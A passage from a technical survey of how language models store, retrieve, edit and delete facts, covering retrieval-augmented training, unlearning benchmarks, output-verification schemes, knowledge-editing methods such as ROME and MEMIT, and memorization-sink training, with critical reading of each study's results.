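Feldman and colleagues also compared the special training with text retrieval, which an engineer can add to any model, to see whether the training was worth the effort. They used models trained on 90 billion tokens from the web. The retrieval system ran a keyword search over Wikipedia and put four 100-word passages into the model's input.

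| Model (360M parameters, trained on web text) | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with text retrieval | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with text retrieval | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM did better than text retrieval on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified, whose questions are about obscure subjects or details. Text retrieval did somewhat better on TriviaQA and much better on T-REx (86.4 to 54.5). LMLM had the same weakness on T-REx, and Zhao and colleagues suggested that this was because full passages cover more than single facts. The form of the test probably matters too, since a T-REx statement reads like a sentence from an encyclopedia and a keyword search may find a passage that completes it almost word for word.

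Adding text retrieval to Co-LMLM gave the best score on all four tests, though it beat ordinary retrieval by only 0.1 points on T-REx. So the two methods can work together, but combining them reintroduces passages that mix several facts.

### Deleting entries

Separate entries should make deletion easy, and both Cornell studies tested this on a benchmark named TOFU, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, no model can have learned about them elsewhere. A system first learns about all 200 and then has to forget 5% of them (10 authors). It is then compared with a model that learned about only the other 190.

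Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a database on TOFU, and Feldman and colleagues did the same with Co-LMLM. Both groups made the model forget 10 authors by deleting their database entries and changing nothing else. In both studies, a statistical test then found no significant difference between the model's behaviour on those authors and the comparison model's. Performance on the remaining authors and on general facts did not decline. Negative preference optimization, a leading method that removes facts by further training, also damaged answers about authors the model was supposed to keep.

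This is the best result for complete removal among the designs considered so far, and it was possible because masked training had kept the values out of the weights. The result has limits. The lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a small one, particularly with only 200 questions about the deleted authors. TOFU also makes the entries easy to identify, because each fact belongs to one invented person and comes from a known set of documents.

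Facts about the real world are harder to keep out of the weights. Feldman and colleagues checked their annotations on parts of 25 Wikipedia articles and found that the annotators missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. The model trains on a missed fact like any other text. If misses are random, a fact that appears 100 times in the training data will go unmasked two or three times on average.

The annotators also leave some facts in the weights on purpose. Their instructions are to mark only information that someone might search for and to skip facts such as "Paris is the capital of France."

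Even after an entry is cleanly deleted, the model can still answer from its weights or from the closest remaining entry, which is about someone else. TOFU counts deleting the facts about an author as successful if the model behaves like one that never learned about that author, but such a model can still invent a birthplace when asked for one.

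## The view that only copying or checking the output can exclude fabrication

Each design so far lets a language model write at least part of the final text, and the model can add claims that no entry supports. Some researchers conclude that restricting what a system may show the user matters more than where it keeps its facts. For example, Solatorio (2025) calls invented figures a "presentation-layer problem" in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, because a model can receive the right number and still write a different one. A system can prevent this by copying its answer from a store, or by checking the model's text and withholding whatever fails.

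### Copying a stored answer

*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) shows what copying can guarantee. It combines a frozen language model and two trained memory networks with a separate store of questions and answers. For each new question, the system retrieves the entry whose stored question is most similar. This search always returns an entry, so the system needs a gate to determine whether to use it.

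The gate is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that estimates the probability that the retrieved answer is correct. Its inputs include how well the entry matched, how far it was ahead of the runner-up, and how probable the networks find the first token of the stored answer. If the gate rejects the entry, the networks answer alone. If it accepts, the probability of each possible next token y becomes

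p(y) = 0.2 p_core(y) + 0.8 × [1 if y is the next token of the stored answer, otherwise 0],

where p_core is the probability from the networks. The stored token therefore has a probability of at least 0.8, and any other token has at most 0.2. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it must reproduce the stored answer exactly, whatever the weights contain. Any weight above 0.5 would be enough. In kNN-LM the store had a weight of only 0.25, which is why the model could override a perfect lookup.

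The proof fails if the system samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. In the worst case, the networks themselves give the stored tokens no probability. Each stored token is then picked with probability 0.8, and a five-token answer comes out intact with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the networks give each stored token a probability of 0.5, this rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. A system that inserted the stored answer directly as text would avoid the problem.

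Exact copying helps only if the gate accepts the right entries. To test this, Lu and colleagues chose 200 questions that the networks answered wrongly and wrote the correct answers into an empty store. The share of exact answers rose from 0.5% to 100% with Llama 3.1 8B and to 99.5% with Mistral 7B. They also asked each model 200 questions that it already answered correctly and whose answers weren't in the store. Across these 400 queries, the gate wrongly accepted an entry once, changing the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name* from 2017 to "May 11, 2018".

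This was an easy test, because the store held only 200 facts and the questions had the same wording as the stored ones. Lu and colleagues warn that a larger store makes the gate more likely to accept a wrong entry. For questions of this kind, they set the gate to accept any entry with an estimated probability of at least 0.35, so it can accept an answer that is probably wrong. When the gate rejects an entry, nothing stops the networks from fabricating an answer. On HotpotQA, the full system based on Mistral gave an exactly correct answer to only 23% of questions.

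The gate worked much better than a trained router at setting how much weight to give the store. The same entries added about 8 to 9 points on three sets of questions with the gate, but only about 1 point with the router. The store was empty or nearly empty during training, so the router had learned to ignore it.

### Quotations and numbers

Systems can also copy longer passages. The software developer Simon Willison's blog describes a method that Matt Yeung named Deterministic Quoting. The software copies quotations from the source documents and presents them with the answer, so the model cannot reword them.

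Anthropic's *Citations* describes a commercial version for Claude. The software splits each document into sentences, and Claude marks its claims with pointers to the sentences that support them. The software then extracts the quoted text from the document. Anthropic says citations are therefore "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents".

The guarantee covers the quotation but not the claim beside it. If Claude wrote that the grass is blue and cited a sentence in a document stating that the grass is green, the pointer to that sentence would still be valid. Some claims may also have no citation. Anthropic advises developers who use the feature to fill in fields from a document to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the service guarantees neither. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it said that citing the text would "minimize hallucinations",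 which is weaker than preventing them.

A stricter system would show only quotations. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built one for more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. It can output only sentences that appear in its converted copies of the papers, and they describe it as hallucination-free. But a model still has to choose which passages to show.

To test this choice, the researchers took 20 search queries and five retrieved sections of text for each. They marked the passages that helped answer the query and found that 53 of the 100 sections contained none. The best model, a small one trained for the task, had a word-level F1 of 53.6. About 65% of the words it selected were marked, and it found about 45% of the marked words. The best general-purpose language model scored 48.7. The test is small, and the researchers acknowledge that judging relevance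 often required specialist knowledge.

One query was about the number of training examples left after downsampling (discarding some of the data) in hate speech detection. A retrieved section gave a dataset's size but didn't mention downsampling. The best model correctly selected nothing, but four others quoted irrelevant text from the section, including dataset sizes. A reader could mistake a genuine number from the paper for the answer.

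Numbers need a more flexible rule than quotations, because writers often round them. In Solatorio's protocol, the model tags each number with the identifier of a data entry, such as one recording that the Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2024. Before the text appears on screen, a separate program compares the number with the entry. It marks the number as verified if the two match under a stated rule, which might require exact equality or allow rounding. All other numbers appear without the mark or with a warning.

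Solatorio proves that every number marked as verified matches an entry, because the program adds the mark only after it finds a match. The model can't forge the mark by writing a tick, since the program ignores such symbols.

How strict the check is depends on the matching rule. Solatorio gives "6%" as an example of a wrong figure for Philippine growth, but the program would verify it under a rule that allowed rounding to whole numbers. The program also checks only the number, not the sentence around it. If the model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% and attached the Philippine entry, the number would pass, and the reader would have to notice the mismatch in the entry's details. Solatorio states that the protocol does not guarantee sound reasoning or true data.

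### Checking statements against a graph

The Licensing Oracle, which Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, introduced in November 2025, checks whole statements. Graph-constrained decoding limits the model while it writes, but the oracle checks the finished response before the user sees it:

- The system retrieves the part of a knowledge graph that relates to the question, and the model writes a response from it.
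- A second model extracts the factual claims in the response as triples.
- A program checks that each triple is in the graph and breaks none of a set of rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth.
- If any claim fails, the system replaces the whole response with "I don't know".

Ackermann and Emanuilov compared this with finetuning (further training) and text retrieval on questions about rivers in the United States.

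| System | Questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7,839 | 16.7 |
| Gemma, finetuned on the facts | 17,725 | 8.5 |
| Gemma, finetuned to abstain when unsure | 17,725 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12,174 | 50.1 |
| Gemini with text retrieval | 23,781 | 89.5 |
| Graph retrieval with the Licensing Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1 |

Finetuning on the facts halved Gemma's accuracy. Training it to abstain didn't help much, because only 56.7% of its refusals were appropriate. The oracle was no more accurate than text retrieval, so its advantage lies in how it handled the remaining 11% or so of questions. The retrieval system had no way to abstain and answered these questions wrongly. The oracle gave no false answers to questions that the graph couldn't settle, and every answer it approved was correct. If those figures are right, the oracle must have declined the questions it didn't answer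 correctly.

The test was small. Its graph held 118,047 triples about rivers, and the questions came from the same data. A second test, with 595 questions about which philosophers influenced each other, gave almost identical results. Real users also ask about things that a graph doesn't contain or name clearly, and Ackermann and Emanuilov note that the oracle can't resolve a question such as "Which Colorado?"

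Several other details weaken the result. Each figure comes from a single run, and the systems answered different numbers of questions. The evaluation assumed that the second model extracts every claim perfectly, but the oracle can't check a claim that this model misses. A language model also supplied about 15% of the graph's attributes, including some river measurements, and the oracle would accept any measurement that the model made up. The system rejected only 50% of the claims that broke its rules.

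Ackermann and Emanuilov call the oracle "necessary and sufficient" for preventing hallucination in domains with structured knowledge. The design supports a narrower guarantee, that every claim the extractor finds in a released answer has a matching triple in the graph. The triple may still be false, and even a true triple may not answer the question.

### Combining several checks

Any single check may miss some errors, so a system could use several. In July 2026, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues proposed such a system, HALO, in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. They work at FlowX.AI, which sells software for building AI agents. Despite the title, they accept that any language model can hallucinate and that some errors will still reach users. They claim that a system around the model can block most errors.

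HALO has six layers. It answers from approved documents, runs the model in fixed workflows, checks each output, declines to answer if the evidence is weak, keeps a log and monitors quality over time. The paper describes the escape rate, the share of errors that reach the user, as the product of the layers' miss rates. But a log doesn't stop an error from reaching the user, and monitoring mostly helps with later answers, so the product for a given answer shouldn't include these two layers.

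The product also depends on the checks being independent. For two checks,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If the checks are independent, the second misses 10% of the errors that got past the first, so 1% of all errors escape. If the second misses half of the errors that got past the first, 5% escape. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, 10% escape, the same as with one check.

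When one language model judges another, both are likely to miss the same errors, because both tend to accept plausible text. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge this and add a check that compares values directly with the source document. In their example, an invoice total is €1,234.56. If the model copies it correctly, the value scores 1.0. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, the check can't find that number in the document or next to the label "Total Due". The wrong number still scores 0.30 because it has a valid format and a plausible size, and the system sends the document to a person.

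They tested a simplified version of this check, not the company's product, on 2,700 responses from a public collection in which people had marked unsupported text. They measured AUROC, the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen response with an error as riskier than a randomly chosen response without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Matching against the source | 0.640 |
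| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.846 |
| Average of matching and Claude | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.843 |
| Average of matching and GPT | 0.837 |

Averaging the two checks was slightly worse than using the judge alone. Răduță and colleagues suggest that combining them differently, such as by rejecting a response if either check fails, might help. That would catch more errors but also reject more good answers. Răduță and colleagues don't report how often both checks miss the same error, which is needed to calculate an escape rate.

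Matching worked best on text written from structured records, with an AUROC of 0.667, and was close to chance on answers to questions, at 0.569. Using it to discard the half of the responses with the weakest support raised the error-free share from 65.1% to 76.0%, so almost a quarter of the responses that passed still contained unsupported text. The test covers only two of HALO's checks, but it provides no evidence that the full system brings that rate close to zero.

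### Removing claims to reach a target error rate

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which lets the user choose an error rate α. The system then removes doubtful claims from the output until the chance that any false claim remains is at most α. The method works with any language model and doesn't need a store of facts.

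The system first splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 answered the same question five more times, and a claim scored higher if more of those answers contained it. To decide which scores are high enough, people label the claims in the answers to n calibration questions as true or false. For each question i, the system finds rᵢ, the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. It then sorts these values and uses the k-th smallest as the cut-off for new questions, where

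k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 49 calibration questions and α = 20%, k is 50 × 0.8 = 40. If a new question is drawn in the same way as the other 49, its lowest safe cut-off is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 50. The chance that it ranks in the first 40 is 40/50, or 80%, and in those cases the chosen cut-off removes every false claim. This proof holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the system then has to remove more true claims to reach the target.

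Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. About a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Removing about half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points. On mathematics problems, removing only about 10% produced a similar gain.

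The guarantee concerns truth as judged by human labellers, so it goes further than matching a store. But it allows a share α of the answers to contain false claims, and only the average across questions has to meet the target. If a fifth of the questions were about obscure people and the rest about famous ones, a system could be wrong about every obscure person, right about every famous one, and still reach 80%. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration questions. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points across calibration sets.

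The method also assumes that an answer is factual if and only if every claim in it is. This assumption works less well for reasoning, where one step may depend on another that the system has removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. Another variant, *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), returns a set of answers and is designed to guarantee that at least one is correct, but the user must still work out which one.

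The proof requires new questions and answers to resemble those used for calibration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested cases where they differ, using models that had received reference text containing the answer. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the new ones from a different model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. The share also fell sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones.

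Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the results back to the target, but many more answers were then empty. An empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claim, so a system can meet a strict target by removing everything the model wrote. Chen and colleagues recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

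## Can one fact be isolated inside the weights?

Copying and checking can keep a false statement from reaching the user, but they don't change the model's weights. To correct or delete something a model learned in training, an engineer has to change one fact in the weights without changing the others. Researchers disagree about whether that is possible. Those who build editing methods point to thousands of successful corrections and to neurons that respond to a single person or thing. Others argue that a fact is a pattern in weights that also store many other facts, so an edit must either disturb those facts or merely hide the old answer.

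If a model stores facts separately, an edit should remove the old fact and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The model should also be able to use the new fact like any other, for example when asked whether it is true.

### When an edit leaves other facts alone

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out when an edit made with ROME is lossless, meaning that the layer returns the same values as before for every other fact. ROME treats a feed-forward layer as a linear memory and adds a correction for each new fact. After several edits, the layer's output for another fact, with key kⱼ, has shifted by

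Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)(vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ),

where the sum runs over the edits. The bracket is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer returned just before that edit. It can't be zero, or there would be nothing to edit. The other factor is

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ / (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkᵢ,

where C again summarizes the keys already in use. Unless the shifts from different edits happen to cancel, the other fact stays unchanged only if p is zero for every edit.

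An edit to one fact leaves another intact when their keys are orthogonal after whitening, which rescales the space until the keys in use spread equally in all directions. In the two-fact memory, the keys for Beats Music and Instagram have a dot product of 0.8. When C was computed from those two keys, whitening made them orthogonal, so an edit to Beats Music left Instagram's reading intact.

Suppose the memory also holds a third fact, with the key (0, 1), and C is computed from all three keys. An edit to Beats then shifts Instagram's reading by 0.59 times the edit and the third fact's reading by −0.35 times the edit. No rescaling can put three keys at right angles to one another in two dimensions. In general, a layer can isolate at most as many facts this way as it has neurons. The 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied had 4,096 neurons per layer, so each layer could isolate at most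 4,096 facts.

Hu and colleagues calculated p, a measure of how much two facts overlap, for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. They found overlapping pairs in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. Larger models had more values near zero, so facts seem to overlap less in them.

Some overlaps were extreme. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. It was also 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that the facts in such pairs are closely related. But the names in each pair also end alike, and the first layer has little information beyond the last token, so the similar spelling may be the cause. Editors usually change later layers, where such cases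 may be rarer, although the study found more overlap in those layers in general.

Lossless editing is a strict standard. A small shift in a layer's output usually leaves the right answer with the highest score, so a user would notice nothing after one edit. Over many edits, the shifts can add up. Hu and colleagues call this the fundamental reason that repeated editing fails, but their measurements show that the overlap exists, not how much of the damage it causes.

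### Neurons with one job

Many researchers also doubted that facts could be stored separately, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. This argument is weaker now that Arora and colleagues have shown that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as specially extracted directions.

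However, even a neuron that responds to only one thing may not hold just one fact. Suppose one neuron responds to physicists, a second to Pierre Curie and a third to Robert Millikan. Curie's key is then (1, 1, 0) and Millikan's is (1, 0, 1). Because both keys include the physicist neuron, their dot product is 1, while the dot product of Curie's key with itself is 2. With C = I, an edit to Curie's field therefore shifts Millikan's reading half as much as it shifts Curie's.

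An editor could avoid this by changing only Curie's own neuron. But the model might also rely on that neuron for everything else it recalls about him, as Qwen2.5-7B did with its entity cells. A single fact can also depend on several neurons, as Dai and colleagues found in BERT.

### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

The best argument that facts have findable locations in the weights was that ROME worked best, on average, where causal tracing showed the strongest recall. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this is also true of individual facts by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 (counting from 1), but editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9.

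The researchers then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing result there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

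ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

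Hase and colleagues think that an edit can override information stored elsewhere. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a large addition at one layer can outweigh the contributions of five or ten others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If they are right, a successful edit is not evidence that the original fact was stored in the edited layer. Tracing may still correctly show where a model carries information about a fact. The study tested only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, with short English prompts.

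### What an edit writes

The usual tests of an edit ask for the new fact directly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added questions to which the new answer would be wrong. For example, they changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, then asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" is the wrong answer. They also reversed the test by writing "is not English" into the model and asking what her language is, where "English" is again wrong.

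The experiments tested nine editing methods on two models with four sets of facts, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows how often, in percent, Llama 3 8B gave the edited answer after editing with AlphaEdit.

| Set of facts | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
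| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 |
| WikiCounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 |

On the first three sets, the model usually gave the edited answer even when the question ruled it out. On WikiCounterFact, however, Llama gave the edited answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated questions, whichever method Liu and colleagues used. Their claim that all nine methods collapsed on all four sets is therefore too strong.

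The position of the edit helps explain the failures. These editors write to the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, here the end of "Darrieux". A language model processes text from left to right, so that state is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit adds the same push towards "English" in both cases, and only the later layers can account for "not". Some errors may also come from a general weakness with negation that the model had before editing.

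A second test avoids negation by having the model judge whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" are true or false. After being edited with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the new statements to be true. The edit had linked a name to a word, but the model often couldn't use that link to answer a true-or-false question.

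In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) checked whether edited models still contained the facts that the edits had replaced. If each edit overwrites a fact stored in a separate place, no single change should undo them all. The researchers used 3,000 CounterFact edits to train one mask, a grid of ones and zeros that switches off selected weights in the edited layer. The mask was trained to make the original answer more probable than the new one while removing few weights and changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

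When tested on 1,700 new edits made with ROME and 1,000 made with MEMIT, the mask switched off 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights, depending on the model and method. It made the original answer more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, compared with at most 7.2% without the mask. One mask can't contain the answers for hundreds of subjects it was never trained on, so the original facts must have remained in the model.

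Holmov and colleagues also examined how the edits suppress the old answers. In GPT-2 XL, ROME produced a signal in the edited layer about 35 times as strong as normal. Attention in later layers copied this signal into the answer, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as they had before the edit. On average, the edited model gave the new answer a probability of 0.87, whereas the unedited model gave the original answer 0.045. When the researchers kept the mask on during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits depend on the weights the mask removes.

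This would explain why related answers often stay the same after an edit, since the model still contains the old fact and whatever depends on it. It also means an edit is a poor way to delete private information. The study covers only ROME and MEMIT. The mask failed to restore between 18% and 32% of the new test edits, and the model may have lost some of those facts, or the mask may have missed them.

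### A thousand edits

A knowledge-editing method can do damage that none of its usual measures detect. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where chance is 25%. The unedited Qwen model scored 62.75%.

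Qwen scored 27.5% after editing with AlphaEdit. Mistral scored 24.25% after MEMIT and 21.25% after a form of LoRA training with aggressive settings. In all three cases, edit success was still 1.00 and locality looked normal, so the models could repeat the edited facts even though they had lost the ability to answer exam questions.

MEMIT did much less harm to Qwen, which still scored 60.5%, so editing doesn't always destroy a model. There is no obvious reason why MEMIT worked in one model and failed in the other. To save time, Anand estimated C from 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both rely on this estimate to protect existing knowledge, so they might have caused less damage with all 100,000 samples.

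MEMIT left the Qwen model mostly intact, but it changed how the model balanced its memory against passages it was given. Anand tested 174 facts that no edit had touched, giving the model passages that contradicted its answers. The unedited model relied on its memory for some facts and on the passage for others. After editing, this balance varied much less from fact to fact. In a harder test, the model received one correct, one outdated and one misleading document for each question, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%.

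Anand then tried to find the layer responsible. MEMIT had changed five layers, so Anand applied each layer's change on its own to the original model. None had a noticeable effect. Removing any single change from the fully edited model undid only about half of the effect. The harm came from the five changes together.

### Layers built to hold a table

All these failures occurred in networks that had learned their facts through ordinary training. A feed-forward layer can also hold facts that someone puts there by design. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, give a simple example in which every fact has its own weight. It uses a gated layer, which multiplies two sets of signals:

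output = sum of the entries of ReLU(x) ⊙ Ax.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose the three entries of x stand for Beats Music, Instagram and the relation "owner", and we write a question as the subject minus the relation. The question about Beats is x = (1, 0, −1). ReLU(x) is then (1, 0, 0), so multiplying it by Ax entry by entry keeps only the first entry of Ax, which is A₁₁ − A₁₃. If A₁₁ is 0 and A₁₃ is −5, that entry is 5, which could be a code for Apple. The question about Instagram uses A₂₂ and A₂₃ instead.

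An engineer can therefore change the owner of Beats by changing A₁₃ alone. With d entries in x, the layer can hold up to d(d − 1) facts this way, whereas a plain linear memory can hold only d without interference. The layer passes the tests of isolated writing and exact reading, so weights can hold protected units. But the example requires every question to have this exact form, and the hidden states in a trained model don't have it.

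For more general keys, Dugan and colleagues choose the gate's weights at random, so that each key activates the neurons in a different pattern. They then solve linear equations for the remaining weights, so that every key produces exactly the right short code. A second random matrix expands the code into a vector that scores highest with the right answer. A random choice of this matrix works with probability above two thirds, and an engineer can check the result and draw again if it fails.

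Dugan and colleagues prove that such a layer can store any table of facts, for almost any set of keys and any values that can be told apart. If the values are well spread out, the number of weights grows with the number of facts at the slowest possible rate.

The proof covers only the keys in the table, so it doesn't limit what the network outputs when asked about a company that isn't there. Each weight helps store many facts, because the equations involve all the facts at once. An engineer could change one fact and keep the other answers exactly as they were by solving the equations again, but this requires a complete list of keys, which nobody has for a model that learned its facts from text.

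The researchers edited facts by replacing the whole feed-forward layer. They trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about authors and books, then swapped in a layer with different facts. The transformer gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy, and its prediction error on other words rose by less than 3%. When they changed 10% of the facts, this method scored about twice as high as ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit on a combined measure of editing quality.

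*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, reports that the layers in this demonstration came from ordinary training, so the proof doesn't apply to them. The researchers had also changed the transformer so that it would retrieve facts from that layer and not memorize them elsewhere, for instance by removing the connections that let information bypass the layer. The experiment shows that a whole table of facts can be replaced, but not that the facts inside it are separate.

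### Separating facts during training

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to make a network separate its facts as it learns them. In *Memorization Sinks*, they first showed why separating them afterwards is hard. They trained a small model on children's stories, 100 of which appeared 128 times each. When they removed the neurons that seemed to hold the repeated stories, the model also became worse at predicting new ones. The damage was smaller when the repeated text included strings of random tokens. The model apparently stores ordinary stories in the same neurons it uses for general language ability. They also proved that training a simplified linear network doesn't lead to a solution that separates memorized text from general ability.

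In a follow-up experiment, repeated text could update only a reserved group of neurons. This made the model worse at predicting new stories, because its other neurons couldn't learn from the repeated text. The other neurons also came to depend on the reserved group, so removing it still damaged the model.

Their solution was to let all text update a set of shared neurons and to give each repeated text some additional neurons, called memorization sinks. Each text's sinks are switched off while the model trains on most other texts. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks more than halved the gap between how well the model predicted repeated text and new text. General performance was the same as with ordinary training.

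Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended the idea to about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Their model, NULLs, has a billion parameters, and each feed-forward layer contains 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons. Each article uses 100 of the sink neurons, which a random number generator selects based on the article's title. This selection is the article's mask.

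Some facts settle in the sinks because the sinks forget less, without anyone specifying which facts belong there. Suppose only one article gives a certain mayor's date of birth. The shared neurons start to learn the date whenever the model trains on that article, but updates from millions of other articles then disturb this learning. The article's sink neurons are active for only about one in 80 of the other articles, so they retain the date better and learn it first. Once they predict it correctly, there is little error left for training to correct, and the shared neurons gradually lose any trace of the date. By contrast, when a fact appears in many articles, each mention strengthens it in the shared neurons.

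To remove an article, the researchers replaced its mask with that of the most similar article. They tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions and divided the probability of the right answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones. A ratio above 1 counted as knowing the fact. Removal barely affected facts that also appeared in other articles, but the ratio fell close to zero for most facts found only in the removed article. Two common methods that remove facts by further training damaged both groups of facts at a similar rate.

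Some facts from the removed article survived, even though no other article stated them. A model retrained without the target articles could also answer questions about these facts, which the researchers call "inferred". For example, a model might guess a mayor's native language from the mayor's name and country. Switching off an article can't delete such a fact, because the model can reconstruct it from other knowledge. The results with the mask off closely matched those of the retrained model for unique, inferred and shared facts.

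Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether further training could recover the knowledge they had removed. They trained another model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, assigned the books a single mask, and then switched that mask off. Further training on part of the books brought the knowledge back no faster than a model that had never seen them learned it. When they instead removed the knowledge with negative preference optimization, the method tested earlier on TOFU's invented authors, fewer than ten training steps brought it back. With the mask off, the model still continued the first book's opening sentence fluently, but it wrote about a city council meeting.

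These results are the best evidence that training can isolate information inside the weights, but the isolated units are whole articles rather than single facts, so an engineer can't switch off one sentence and keep the rest of the article. The researchers must also decide before training what counts as a unit, and they have tested only models with a billion parameters.

The articles also share sink neurons. With 6 million articles each using 100 of 8,000, every sink neuron serves about 75,000 articles. The masks work as keys, and two articles have on average only 1.25 of their 100 neurons in common in each layer, a normalized overlap of 0.0125, compared with 0.8 for the two keys in the two-fact memory. NULLs still stores facts in shared weights, but assigning the keys in advance keeps the interference small. When the researchers made the masks overlap more, the model learned fewer facts,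 and slightly more of them leaked into the shared neurons.

The sharing matters most for permanent deletion. Switching off a mask leaves the information in the weights, and anyone who has the model and knows the title can generate the mask again. Ghosal and colleagues suggest permanently removing the article by setting its sink neurons to zero. Each deletion would also remove about 1.25% of the neurons that any other article uses. One deletion might do little harm, but after 80 only about 37% of the sink neurons would be left.

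## Does lookup return the right fact, or report that there is none?

A store outside the weights avoids this sharing, but the system can still retrieve the wrong entry. If a user asks who owns Beats Music and the system fetches the entry for Instagram, the answer will be wrong even if both entries are intact. If the store has no entry for a company, the system should report that instead of returning the closest match.

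Systems look up entries in two main ways. A similarity search returns the entry whose key has the largest dot product with the question's vector, so it always returns something unless the store is empty. An exact lookup computes one address from the question and returns nothing if that address is empty. It can still miss a fact the store holds, but the failure is visible.

### Thresholds

A similarity search can report that a fact is missing if it accepts only entries that score at least some threshold τ. A false acceptance occurs when the store has no answer but some other entry scores at least τ. A false rejection occurs when the right entry is in the store but scores below τ. Raising τ makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common.

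Sometimes no threshold τ can accept every right entry and reject every wrong one. In the two-fact memory, the question about a company that wasn't stored had a similarity of 0.96 to Instagram's key. Suppose a reworded question about Beats Music has the vector (0.9, −0.44), so its similarity to the Beats key is 0.9. Then τ must be at most 0.9 to accept the Beats entry, but above 0.96 to reject Instagram's entry for the missing company.

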